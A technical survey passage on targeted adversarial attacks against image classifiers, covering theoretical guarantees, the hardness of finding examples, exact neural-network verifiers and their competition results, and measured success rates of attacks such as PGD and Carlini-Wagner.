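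For V₀ = 1/10 the extra distance is 0.86, in a cube of any dimension. The distance allowed in the second stage can grow with the size of the picture, so the fixed extra distance matters less and less. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues express this with the mean squared error γ = ε²/n. If γ is the error in the untargeted guarantee, then the targeted guarantee needs at most about

γ · (1 + √(ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ)))²

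and the probability that the guarantee fails for a random picture of the source class is at most U·e^(−πnγ). With γ = 0.0001, a typical change of 0.01 per number, the multipliers are:

| Resolution (colour) | n | V₀ = 1/10 | V₀ = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 1.26 | 1.47 |

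The paper's last formula has an extra 2 in front of the square root that the condition just above it lacks. With that 2, the first and last entries for V₀ = 1/10 would be 6.5 and 1.56. With or without it, the multiplier tends to 1 as n grows.

The multiplier also depends on γ. At γ = 0.000001 and V₀ = 1/10, it is 76 at the lowest resolution and 5.0 at the highest. Targeting a chosen class requires little extra budget only when the untargeted budget is already much larger than 0.86.

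The multiplier compares two guaranteed budgets and does not limit the ratio between the true minimum distortions. For example, a classifier could label the darkest tenth of all pictures C and divide the rest by brightness into alternating stripes of A and B, each 0.01 wide. A picture of average brightness is at most 0.005 from a different label but about 0.37 from C, so its minimum squared distortion is more than 5,000 times larger when C is the chosen target. The theorem still holds for this classifier because both distances are within their guarantees.

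Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove the result for labels that differ from the original picture's true class. If success required the classifier to mislabel the changed picture, they would also have to assume that it already mistakes some pictures of the source class for the target class.

### Are photographs spread widely enough?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the density assumption on three datasets and found that it fails badly. For each class, they drew the smallest box around its pictures with sides along the directions in which the pictures vary most. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a more tightly packed class. At 64 by 64 pixels, λ averaged 1.82 for photographs of vegetable seeds, 1.53 for photographs of food and 2.02 for AI-generated images.

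If a class lies inside such a box, its density must reach at least e^(λn) somewhere, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless πγ exceeds λ. For the seeds, this requires a mean squared error above 0.58, while two pictures of random noise differ by only about 0.17. The attacks in the same paper typically succeeded with errors between 0.0001 and 0.000001, thousands of times too small for the theorem to cover them.

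The box volumes are rough estimates. Measuring a box in n dimensions takes more than n pictures, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. They report that λ rises with resolution, to 2.91 for the seeds at 96 by 96 pixels. Part of that rise may come from the method, since 30,000 related pictures barely outnumber the 27,648 dimensions at that size, which can make the box look thinner than it should. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the guarantee to apply, and the lowest value they list for a single class is 0.66, for pizza at 32 by 32 pixels.

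### Does every class fill enough of the cube?

The minimum volume V₀ is harder to check. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a non-negligible share of the cube, and that the average share with m classes is 1/m. They consider it natural to assume a lower limit on each class's share, but they do not measure one.

Their own box measurements weaken this argument. If the photographs of a class fit into a volume of e^(−1.82n), a classifier can label them all correctly with a region hardly larger than that. Nearly all of the cube is noise that doesn't look like any class, and a classifier can be accurate on photographs however it divides that noise, even if it gives almost all of it to one label.

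Shafahi and colleagues note that at least one of ImageNet's thousand classes occupies no more than a thousandth of the cube. That class could occupy far less, because the average share does not determine the smallest one.

How much this matters depends on how small the regions are. The added distance depends on V₀ only through its logarithm, so a class that fills a millionth of the cube adds 2.1, compared with 0.86 for a class that fills a tenth. Having a thousand classes is therefore not an obstacle by itself. But if the volume of a region shrinks like e^(−λn), then ε₀ grows in proportion to √n, and the extra mean squared error stays at about λ/π however high the resolution. Without measurements of the regions of trained networks, we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

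A classifier can avoid the targeted theorem's guarantee more easily if it can answer "don't know". Shafahi and colleagues observe that such a classifier can assign real labels to only a very small part of the cube of possible images. An attacker could still push an image into "don't know", but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the attacker can reach any of the real classes.

### When a robust classifier can exist

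The same tight packing that empties the guarantees may make robustness possible. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that it is a requirement. If some classifier resists all changes of L2 size ε on all but a share δ of pictures, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its pictures inside a volume proportional to e^(−nε). The safe pictures of a class lie more than ε inside its decision region, and in many dimensions, trimming a layer of thickness ε from any region removes almost all of its volume. (Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", which is easily confused with concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" instead.)

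Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if each class is tightly packed into a small volume and these volumes are far enough apart, except for a small overlap. The second condition is needed because two classes could be packed into the same small volume. The classifier assigns each class its own volume plus a margin of ε.

Their example uses the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Class 1 occupies a small cap of points within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and every distance from P up to 0.1 is equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the classes perfectly. An attacker who can move a point by at most 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of class 1 across the cut, and in high dimensions almost no points of class 2 lie within 0.01 of the cut. Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee here, because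 the density of class 1 is unbounded near P.

This result is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that such peaks are absent. It doesn't show that trained networks are robust, because Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists but give no general method for building one. For photographs, the box measurements support the packing condition, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation condition generally too hard to test. Neither line of theory therefore establishes whether a small targeted change must exist for real photographs.

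### What the attacks cost in practice

The theory is inconclusive, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the effect of image resolution directly. They used three datasets: VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 dishes) and ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which of ten AI image generators made a picture. They shrank the same pictures to four resolutions and trained 192 networks, using four architectures and four levels of defence. One of the defences was adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data.

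They then ran PGD with a perturbation limit too large to constrain it and stopped as soon as the attack succeeded. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the pictures. Because PGD does not look for the closest adversarial example, these figures are upper bounds on the error needed.

The table gives the targeted error divided by the untargeted error for the most robust network at each resolution. The first number in each cell is for the average target and the second is for the hardest.

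| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 / 6.3 | 3.3 / 4.5 | 2.2 / 3.0 | 2.3 / 3.2 |
| Food-30 | 3.6 / 5.5 | 3.2 / 5.0 | 2.9 / 4.2 | 2.6 / 4.4 |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 / 6.5 | 2.3 / 3.4 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 3.9 / 6.5 |

Targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the squared distance of untargeted attacks on average, and 3.0 to 6.5 times for the hardest target, so the changes to the image were about 1.5 to 2.5 times as large. No pair of source and target classes proved practically impossible to attack, although an attack with no effective limit on distance should usually succeed eventually.

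The ratio mostly falls as resolution rises, as the theorem predicts, but on ResynthDB it returns to about its starting value at the top resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical noise, since the changes there are extremely small. Another possible cause is that the most robust network on ResynthDB differed across 128, 256 and 400 pixels, so the row combines the effects of changing resolution and changing networks. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every resolution. Its average ratio fell steadily from 3.6 to 2.6.

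The theorem fits the direction of the measured trend better than the sizes of the ratios. If the 30 regions in Food-30 had equal volumes, the formula would give ratios of about 2.3 at the lowest resolution and 1.4 at the highest for the measured untargeted errors. The paper also states that the absolute gap between the two errors shrinks throughout, but its figures for the hardest target on ResynthDB show a slight rise at the last step, from 0.0000176 to 0.0000180.

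The untargeted error fell from the lowest to the highest resolution, by a factor of roughly 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB. A result of Shafahi and colleagues suggests that more pixels do not make attacks unavoidable. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels and proved that the best achievable robustness, measured per pixel, stays the same.

Part of their proof carries over to photographs. A classifier could average each 4 by 4 block of a 256 by 256 pixel picture and pass the result to a 64 by 64 pixel classifier. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a change, so an attack on the combined system, targeted or not, would need at least as large an error as the same attack on the small classifier. The combined system would lose the accuracy that fine detail provides, but it shows that the measured fall is a property of the networks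 people train, not a necessary result of having more pixels.

### Why finding an example can be hard

Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given perturbation budget is NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A proposed adversarial example can be checked quickly, but a method that always decided quickly whether one exists would also provide fast solutions to a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known.

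The check for a targeted adversarial example goes through each combination of hidden units that could be on. Once the combination is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly determine whether any image within an L-infinity budget turns on exactly those units and gets the target label. The difficulty is that the number of combinations can double with every hidden unit.

To see why no shortcut is likely, we can build a network that encodes a logic puzzle. The puzzle has s statements such as "a or not-b or c", each about three different variables, and asks whether some choice of true and false makes them all true. This is a classic NP-complete problem. Make a grey picture with one pixel per variable, all at 0.5, and allow changes of up to 0.5. Black (0) stands for false and white (1) for true. Give the network two classes with these logits:

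- rival: s − ½
- target: the sum over all statements of min(1, a + (1 − b) + c), minus s times the sum over all pixels p of min(p, 1 − p)

In a black-and-white picture, each true statement adds 1 to the target logit and each false one adds 0. If the puzzle has a solution, the target logit can reach s, and the classifier then picks the target class. If it has none, the target logit is at most s − 1 for any black-and-white picture. Grey pixels can't raise this limit. Rounding a pixel to black or white lowers each of the s statements' contributions by at most the distance the pixel moves, and it removes a penalty of s times that distance, so the target logit never falls. A targeted adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. One hidden layer of ReLU units can compute both kinds of minimum, so the problem can be this hard even for a shallow network with two classes.

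The result concerns the worst case. Image classifiers are not trained to encode logic puzzles, and exact solvers can solve many individual instances on small networks.

### What gradient steps provably find

Adversarial examples are easy to find for networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies such networks with a single output, whose sign is the label. It proves that if each layer is much narrower than the one before, following the gradient in very small steps almost always flips the sign. The required L2 distance is about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of input values.

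Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for a random two-layer network, under mild limits on width. If the input is scaled to have length √d, the output and its gradient are both around 1 in size, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. The network is therefore almost linear near the input, and a step of fixed length changes the sign of the output. For d = 12,288, the input has length 111, and a step of length 2 would change it by less than 2%. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) also proves that a vanishingly small relative change is enough for two layers.

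Proofs for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a picture, came later. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that nearby adversarial examples exist but gave no algorithm for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, then proved that a single gradient step finds one with a probability of at least 95%. Their theorem requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, and it requires the number of channels to fall by at least a fixed factor from each layer to the next. Networks for photographs usually widen instead, going from three colour channels to dozens in the first layer.

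These theorems cover only two classes, so any input that leaves the original class reaches the target. A rough calculation suggests that a chosen class would also be easy to reach in a random network with several outputs. If the output weights are independent, the gradients of different logits are almost orthogonal, so a step along the target logit's gradient raises that logit and barely changes the others.

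Training removes that independence, because similar classes come to rely on the same features. In the two-input classifier with logits A, B and C, the gradients of B and C are (1, 4) and (2, 1), about 49 degrees apart, and the single gradient step towards C ended in B. Training can also remove the near-linearity that the one-step results depend on. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained on one-step attacks become somewhat resistant to them but remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge.

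## Exact solvers and what they reveal about failed attacks

When a targeted attack fails, either no image within the budget receives the target label, or one does and the search missed it. The failed run looks the same in both cases. A complete verifier can distinguish them because, given enough time, it either returns an adversarial example within the budget or proves that none exists. The problem is NP-complete, so this can take impractically long, and studies that use complete verifiers usually leave some cases undecided.

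### Writing the attack as constraints

The two-input classifier with logits A = 2, B = x₁ + 4x₂ and C = 2x₁ + x₂ shows the idea without hidden units. An attack with target C must keep both inputs between −ε and ε and satisfy 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 (C against A) and x₁ ≥ 3x₂ (C against B), if we count ties as successes. The smallest budget ε that allows a solution is 6/7, about 0.857. A linear-programming solver therefore proves that no point satisfies the constraints at a budget of 0.8, and it returns one that does at 0.9.

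A ReLU network needs something more, because each hidden unit computes h = max(z, 0), which is not linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each such unit a switch, a, that must be 0 or 1. Suppose that z can only lie between −1 and 3 for pictures within the budget. The constraints for the unit are then:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
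- h ≤ 3a
- h ≤ z + (1 − a)

They force h to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. The whole network becomes a list of linear constraints and switches, called a mixed-integer linear program. Targeting a class adds one inequality for each rival class, as in the example above.

If an exact solver proves that no untargeted adversarial example exists, it rules out every target class. If it finds one, it shows only that an attack can reach the class the classifier assigns to that example, and the other target classes remain undecided.

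The solver can avoid trying every combination of switches by first letting them take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem linear and keeps every original solution, though it may add others. If the target still cannot win, it cannot win under any setting of the switches. Otherwise the solver fixes one switch, first at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the test on each half.

Many units need no switch, because z stays positive or stays negative for every perturbation within the budget. In one MNIST classifier with 4,804 hidden units, Tjeng and colleagues found that z could change sign in only about 121 units per picture at a budget of 0.1. Those 121 switches have more than 10³⁶ possible settings, but the solver examined fewer than two branches per picture on average.

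The same calculation can rule out target classes before the search begins. If the highest logit one class could reach is below the lowest logit another could have, the classifier can never output the first class, so a targeted attack on that class must fail, whatever its loss, step size or number of restarts. In that classifier, this eliminated an average of 6.6 of the ten labels per picture. For a network with the same architecture that was trained on PGD attacks, the average was 3.1. The solver has to search to find out whether the remaining labels are reachable.

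### From yes-or-no answers to a minimum distortion

A verifier determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget, and binary search uses these results to find the minimum distortion. The search tracks a budget at which the verifier has proved that no example exists and the distance of the closest example found so far. It then tests the budget halfway between the two and updates one of them based on the result.

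In the two-input classifier, the point (1, 0.1) has the label C, so the search can start with the bounds 0 and 1. No adversarial example exists at 0.5 or 0.75, one exists at 0.875, and none exists at 0.8125. After ten tests, the true minimum of 6/7 lies between the bounds 0.8564 and 0.8574.

If the verifier runs out of time during a test, the lower bound stops rising. The upper bound is then only the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, and the true minimum may be much smaller.

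Tjeng and colleagues have the solver minimise the distance directly instead of using the binary search. Their method was roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier, on targeted attacks against small MNIST networks.

### How close the Carlini-Wagner attack came

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to measure how far an attack's results were from the smallest possible distortion. Reluplex could handle only a few hundred units, so they trained a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden neurons, which was 97% accurate. They attacked ten test images, targeting each of the nine wrong digits in turn, for a total of 90 cases. In each case, the Carlini-Wagner attack, adapted to the L-infinity norm, found a first adversarial example, and a binary search using Reluplex then looked for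 closer ones to a precision of 0.001.

The attack reached the target in every case, but often with a larger change than necessary. The table gives average L-infinity distances. The row for unfinished cases follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Cases | Number | Carlini-Wagner attack | Closest example after the search | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
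| Unfinished | 52 | about 0.078 | about 0.078 | about 2% |
| All | 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |

Only the first row compares the attack with a true minimum. In the unfinished cases, Reluplex ran out of time before it could find closer examples or prove that there were none, so the small gap there doesn't mean that the attack did better. The 6.0% for all 90 cases is therefore a lower limit on the real average gap.

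The 11.6% also comes mainly from image-target pairs with a nearby adversarial example, because the attack needed changes almost twice as large in the unfinished cases as in the finished ones. Results on a second network, trained on PGD attacks, are somewhat reassuring. Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 cases on it, and the average gap was again 11.6%, with distances of 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the true minimum.

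The averages don't show how poorly the attack did on some images. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, so the attack changed the image by 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as it needed to.

Carlini and colleagues traced these results to local minima. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the closest adversarial example and settled near a worse one. When they moved the image a small step towards the closest example before starting, gradient descent found it. Small random steps did not help much, so restarts would not have reliably fixed the problem. Poor results also tended to occur together. On the second network, for example, the true minima for one image of a 9 were 21% to 47% better than the attack's results.

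The study also shows how to use a verifier to find out why attacks fail more often on a defended network. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, the average minimum distortion rose from 0.039 without the defence to 0.165 with it, so the defence had on average moved the adversarial examples further away rather than only hiding them from gradient-based attacks. In 7 of the 35 cases, though, the minimum distortion fell.

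Far fewer results exist for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. The absolute values require an extra ReLU constraint for each of the 784 pixels, and Reluplex finished only 6 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network.

### Examples that PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues tested the other way an attack can fall short, which is failing to find an adversarial example within a fixed budget. They ran PGD and their solver on the MNIST test set and counted any wrong label as a success. For the four networks below, which share an architecture but were trained separately for each budget, the solver determined whether every image had an adversarial example within the budget.

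| L-infinity budget | Wrong without an attack | Wrong after PGD | Adversarial example exists, or already wrong | Share of attackable pictures that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column leaves out pictures that the network already mislabelled, since those need no attack. At a budget of 0.4, PGD failed on more than two in five of the correctly labelled pictures that had an adversarial example. The miss rate rises with the budget, but each row is a different network, so the budget may not be the only cause. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss when the minimum distortion was close to the budget. This fits the Carlini-Wagner results, where an attack that finds a distortion a tenth larger than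 the minimum misses only if the budget falls between the two.

These miss rates are for untargeted attacks, so they do not measure how often PGD would miss adversarial examples for a chosen class. They also depend on PGD's settings, and it might have missed fewer examples with more restarts.

Tjeng and colleagues' solver also worked on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, where it reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the pictures. On an MNIST network with just 500 units, it left about 16% undecided. The number of units that need a switch matters more than the total number, and some training methods keep it small. However, the CIFAR-10 network was a poor classifier, mislabelling 73% of the test pictures even without an attack.

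### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Developers of these programs compare them every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen programs, and α,β-CROWN won (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning program uses graphics processors to calculate limits on the logits for all pictures within the budget at once, and splits the problem into smaller parts when those limits are too loose.

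The table gives its results on five sets of image classifiers.

| Classifiers | Parameters | Cases | No example exists | Example found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 11.5% |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 20% |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 20% |
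| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 38.5% |

The largest network has no undecided cases and the smallest ones have the most, partly because the cases differ in what the attacker may change. The VGG16 cases range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and there are only 18 of them, so we can learn little from them about attacks on ImageNet classifiers in general. Architecture also matters, because vision transformers contain several kinds of non-linear step that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The designers of the vision transformer set had already made its networks shallow and narrow.

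The undecided shares are also not rates for ordinary test pictures, because for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the designers removed pictures that a simple method could prove safe, and α,β-CROWN had 100 seconds for each remaining case. A larger, unfiltered test used six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with 10,000 test pictures for each network and up to 1,000 seconds per picture. α,β-CROWN left a lower share undecided, 5% (2,994 of 60,000 cases), with a range from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks. But training had made these networks easier to verify, and the two for TinyImageNet labelled only about 42% of unaltered pictures correctly.

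The designers of the transformer set removed nearly all images on which PGD, run with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example. α,β-CROWN settled 123 of the remaining cases and proved in each that no adversarial example existed, so PGD had failed because there was none to find. α,β-CROWN did not settle the other 77 cases.

On other sets, PGD found most of the known adversarial examples for networks trained for ordinary image recognition, but it can miss almost all of them on a network built to defeat it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program in the competition, looks for examples with PGD and then tries a quick proof. It found 33 examples on CIFAR-100, as many as α,β-CROWN, and 35 on TinyImageNet, where the best program found 39. On SoundnessBench, whose designers hid adversarial examples where PGD is unlikely to find them, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found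 45.

A verifier's proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. The competition accepts a program's claim that no adversarial example exists unless another program finds a valid one. On the transformer set, a program called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 cases. Those claims may be correct, but the set's designers point out that it contains too few attackable pictures to expose a faulty program.

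Rounding also causes problems, particularly near the minimum distortion, where the target's logit ties with a rival's and a tiny difference can change the label. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks with rounded ones. Since 2026, the competition has required examples to respect the input limits exactly. It accepts an error of up to 0.0001 in the outputs, but an example that relies on this allowance cannot overturn another program's proof.

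### Guarantees about an example already found

A successful attack produces one picture, and a small further change might remove the target label. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, use a verifier to prove that a whole region of pictures around it has the target label. Their method, PARADE, works as follows:

1. Run an attack many times, and draw a box around the examples it finds for one image and one target class.
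2. Use a verifier to calculate a lower limit on the target logit's lead over every rival, for all pictures in the box.
3. If the limit is positive everywhere in the box, stop. Every picture in it has the target label.
4. Otherwise, shrink the box to remove the parts where the limit is worst, while keeping as much total width as possible, and return to step 2.

The verifier in step 2 is fast but incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true statement. It does not need to settle every case, because a smaller box is easier to verify. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, PARADE found a region with more than 1,000 adversarial examples for 193 of the 194 image-target pairs that the attack had solved. For the largest network, with about 62,000 neurons, the median region contained about 10⁵⁷³ examples. The region is smaller than this count may suggest, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers,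 and allowing just two values for each would already give about 10⁹²⁵ pictures.

PARADE can also prove that a label stays the same under every combination of rotation, scaling and similar changes within certain ranges. Sampling alone can badly overestimate such regions. Dimitrov and colleagues made 24 regions with an earlier method based on random samples, and their average success score was 95.5%. They then tested the small corner of each region nearest the original picture. The score was below 50% in 14 of the 24 corners, including 9 where it was zero.

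This guarantee does specify a target class, and it covers every picture in the region for one particular network. But it starts from examples that an attack has already found, so it does not guarantee that an attack will find one for the next image. It also does not show that the region is as close as possible to the original. Dimitrov and colleagues say that the verifiers they rely on do not yet scale to ImageNet.

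*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) offers a weaker guarantee for attackers who can only submit pictures and see the classifier's outputs. It replaces the single adversarial example with a distribution of pictures and proves a lower limit on the probability that a picture drawn from that distribution succeeds. The proof builds on randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and outputs the most common label.

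Some simple statistics show what such a limit means. If 1,000 independent draws all succeed, we can be 95% confident that the true success probability is at least 99.7%. The mathematics of smoothing then limits how much this can fall when the centre of the distribution moves. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, moving the centre by an L2 distance d lowers a success probability p to no less than

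Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the centre by half of σ could reduce 99.7% to 98.8% at worst. An attacker can therefore bring the distribution closer to the original picture and know how much success might be lost, without testing every position.

The calculation works for any fixed definition of success. If success means any wrong label, a limit of 99% guarantees nothing about a chosen class, since the classifier could assign all the successful draws to another class. A guarantee for a target class requires counting only the draws that the classifier assigns to that class. In either case, the probability applies to random draws around one picture on one classifier, and an individual draw can still fail.

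## Laboratory tests with full access to the classifier

Exact solvers cannot yet handle most networks that recognise photographs, so researchers run white-box attacks on a set of test pictures and count the successes. In the best-known result for targeted attacks, Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached the chosen class on every picture they tried. That figure depends on the particular rule they used to count successes, and in later tests success rates also varied with the target, the settings and the software library.

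### A success rate of 100% with no distance limit

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test pictures of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet pictures that Inception v3 labelled correctly. Their own networks were right on 99.5% of MNIST digits and 80% of CIFAR-10 photographs. They wrote one attack for each norm. The L2 attack minimises distance plus a margin loss, and the other two adapt it:

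- The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change did least to lower the loss, and freezes that pixel. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails.
- The L-infinity attack penalises every change above a threshold. Whenever all changes fall below the threshold, it lowers the threshold by a tenth and runs again. Penalising the norm itself worked badly, because only the largest change counts and gradient descent kept swapping one large change for another.

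For comparison, they ran the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version that takes many small steps, and JSMA, an older attack that changes pixels in pairs. For both gradient sign methods, they searched for the smallest budget that produced the target. Each cell in the table gives the share of pictures on which the attack reached its target, first for a random target and then for the hardest one.

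| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, all three norms | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 98% |
| Fast gradient sign | 42% / 0% | 51% / 1% | 2% / 0% |
| JSMA, using logits | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% | not run |

Carlini and Wagner list JSMA as failing on every ImageNet picture, but they never ran it on ImageNet, because comparing all pairs of input values would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. The failures they observed came from the single-step method, which only tries pictures along one line from the original. The iterative method did almost as well as their new attacks.

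An attack in this test succeeded if it produced the target label "no matter how much change was required". With no limit, an attacker could simply replace the picture with a real photograph of the target class. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, point out that adversarial examples are then certain to exist. A failure under this rule therefore means that the search got stuck, while a success means little until we know the distance. These are the average distances for the Carlini-Wagner attacks, for the easiest, a random and the hardest target:

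| Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 | 48 / 410 / 5,200 |
| L2 | 1.36 / 1.76 / 2.60 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.96 / 2.22 |
| L-infinity | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.0092 / 0.013 / 0.019 | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.01 |

The 100% success rates on ImageNet and MNIST involve changes of very different sizes. On ImageNet, a change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. On MNIST, a change of 0.23 is nearly a quarter of the range from black to white, and Carlini and Wagner write that a few of these changes are noticeable, the worst being a 7 that the network labels as a 6.

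They sometimes claim more than their measured distances support. They write that flipping the lowest bit of each ImageNet pixel can produce "any desired label". That flip changes a pixel value by 0.004, which matches the average distance for the easiest target, but a random target needed 0.006. They also write that their attacks always found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks did, yet for the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the iterative method needed 0.0078 and their attack needed 0.0092.

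An average distance can rule out some success rates at a fixed budget, but it doesn't determine the rate. For example, at an L-infinity budget of 0.2 on MNIST, the attack cannot have reached the hardest target for every picture, because the average distance was 0.23. The full list of distances would give the success rate at every budget. Croce and Hein stress that one run of an attack that looks for the smallest change covers all budgets, whereas PGD needs a new run for each.

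### Why some losses failed even without a limit

Carlini and Wagner also compared seven losses on 1,000 MNIST cases, again with no limit on distance. Four of the seven, including cross-entropy and the margin loss, reached every target, but the other three often failed.

One of those three is also a margin, but it uses probabilities instead of logits. It subtracts the target's probability from the highest probability among the other classes. Both margins are below zero for exactly the same pictures, yet attacks using the probability version reached only 44% of random targets and 18% of the hardest ones. Attacks using a smoothed form of it reached 17% of the hardest targets, and those using a loss that measures how far the target's probability falls short of one half reached 24% of them.

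A loss can therefore express the goal exactly and still guide the search badly, here because the target's probability is almost flat near the original picture. How the attack kept pixels between 0 and 1 also affected how often the poor losses succeeded. When Carlini and Wagner clipped pixels after every step instead of using the tanh formula, the probability margin's success rate on the hardest targets rose from 18% to 53%.

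The distances in this comparison show a trap. For the probability margin, the average fell from 4.55 for the easiest target to 3.22 for a random one and 2.93 for the hardest, as if harder targets were closer. But each average includes only the successful attacks. As the targets got harder, the attack failed on more of the cases that needed large changes, and the easy ones remained. With the logit margin, which never failed, the average rose from 1.94 to 6.03. (These distances are not comparable with the main results, which give about half as much for random MNIST targets with the same loss.)

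### Near and distant target classes

Experimenters often choose the target class at random or use the class the classifier gives the lowest probability. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, object that the least likely class varies from picture to picture and may depend on incidental background details. They instead used a language model to rank the other class names by similarity in meaning to each ImageNet class, and took the most and least similar as the near and distant targets.

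The tests covered five attacks on three ImageNet networks, using pictures from a 2017 attack competition. The table gives the range of results across the three networks for targets chosen using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text. SPSA estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. The momentum method is a variant of PGD that carries over part of each step to the next.

| Attack | Near target reached | Distant target reached | Label changed at all (distant target) |
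|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 12–27% | 0–1% | 88–94% |
| SPSA | 20–36% | 0–1% | 90–97% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 26–47% | 1–9% | 1–9% |
| Momentum iterative | 94–100% | 80–100% | 98–100% |
| PGD | 99–100% | 99–100% | 100% |

The choice of target made almost no difference for PGD but a large difference for the weaker attacks. When aimed at a distant target, the fast gradient attack nearly always changed the label but hardly ever to that target, so most of its results were unintended misclassifications. When the Carlini-Wagner attack missed a distant target, it almost always left the original label in place.

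The Carlini-Wagner attack's success rates of 1% to 9% look odd because the attack has no distance limit and earlier reached 100% on ImageNet. Filus and Cruz-Duarte treat it as a weak attack, but a shorter search or a poor choice of the constant c could also explain the low rates. They do not state a perturbation budget, so we cannot tell how large a change PGD needed for its near-perfect success rate.

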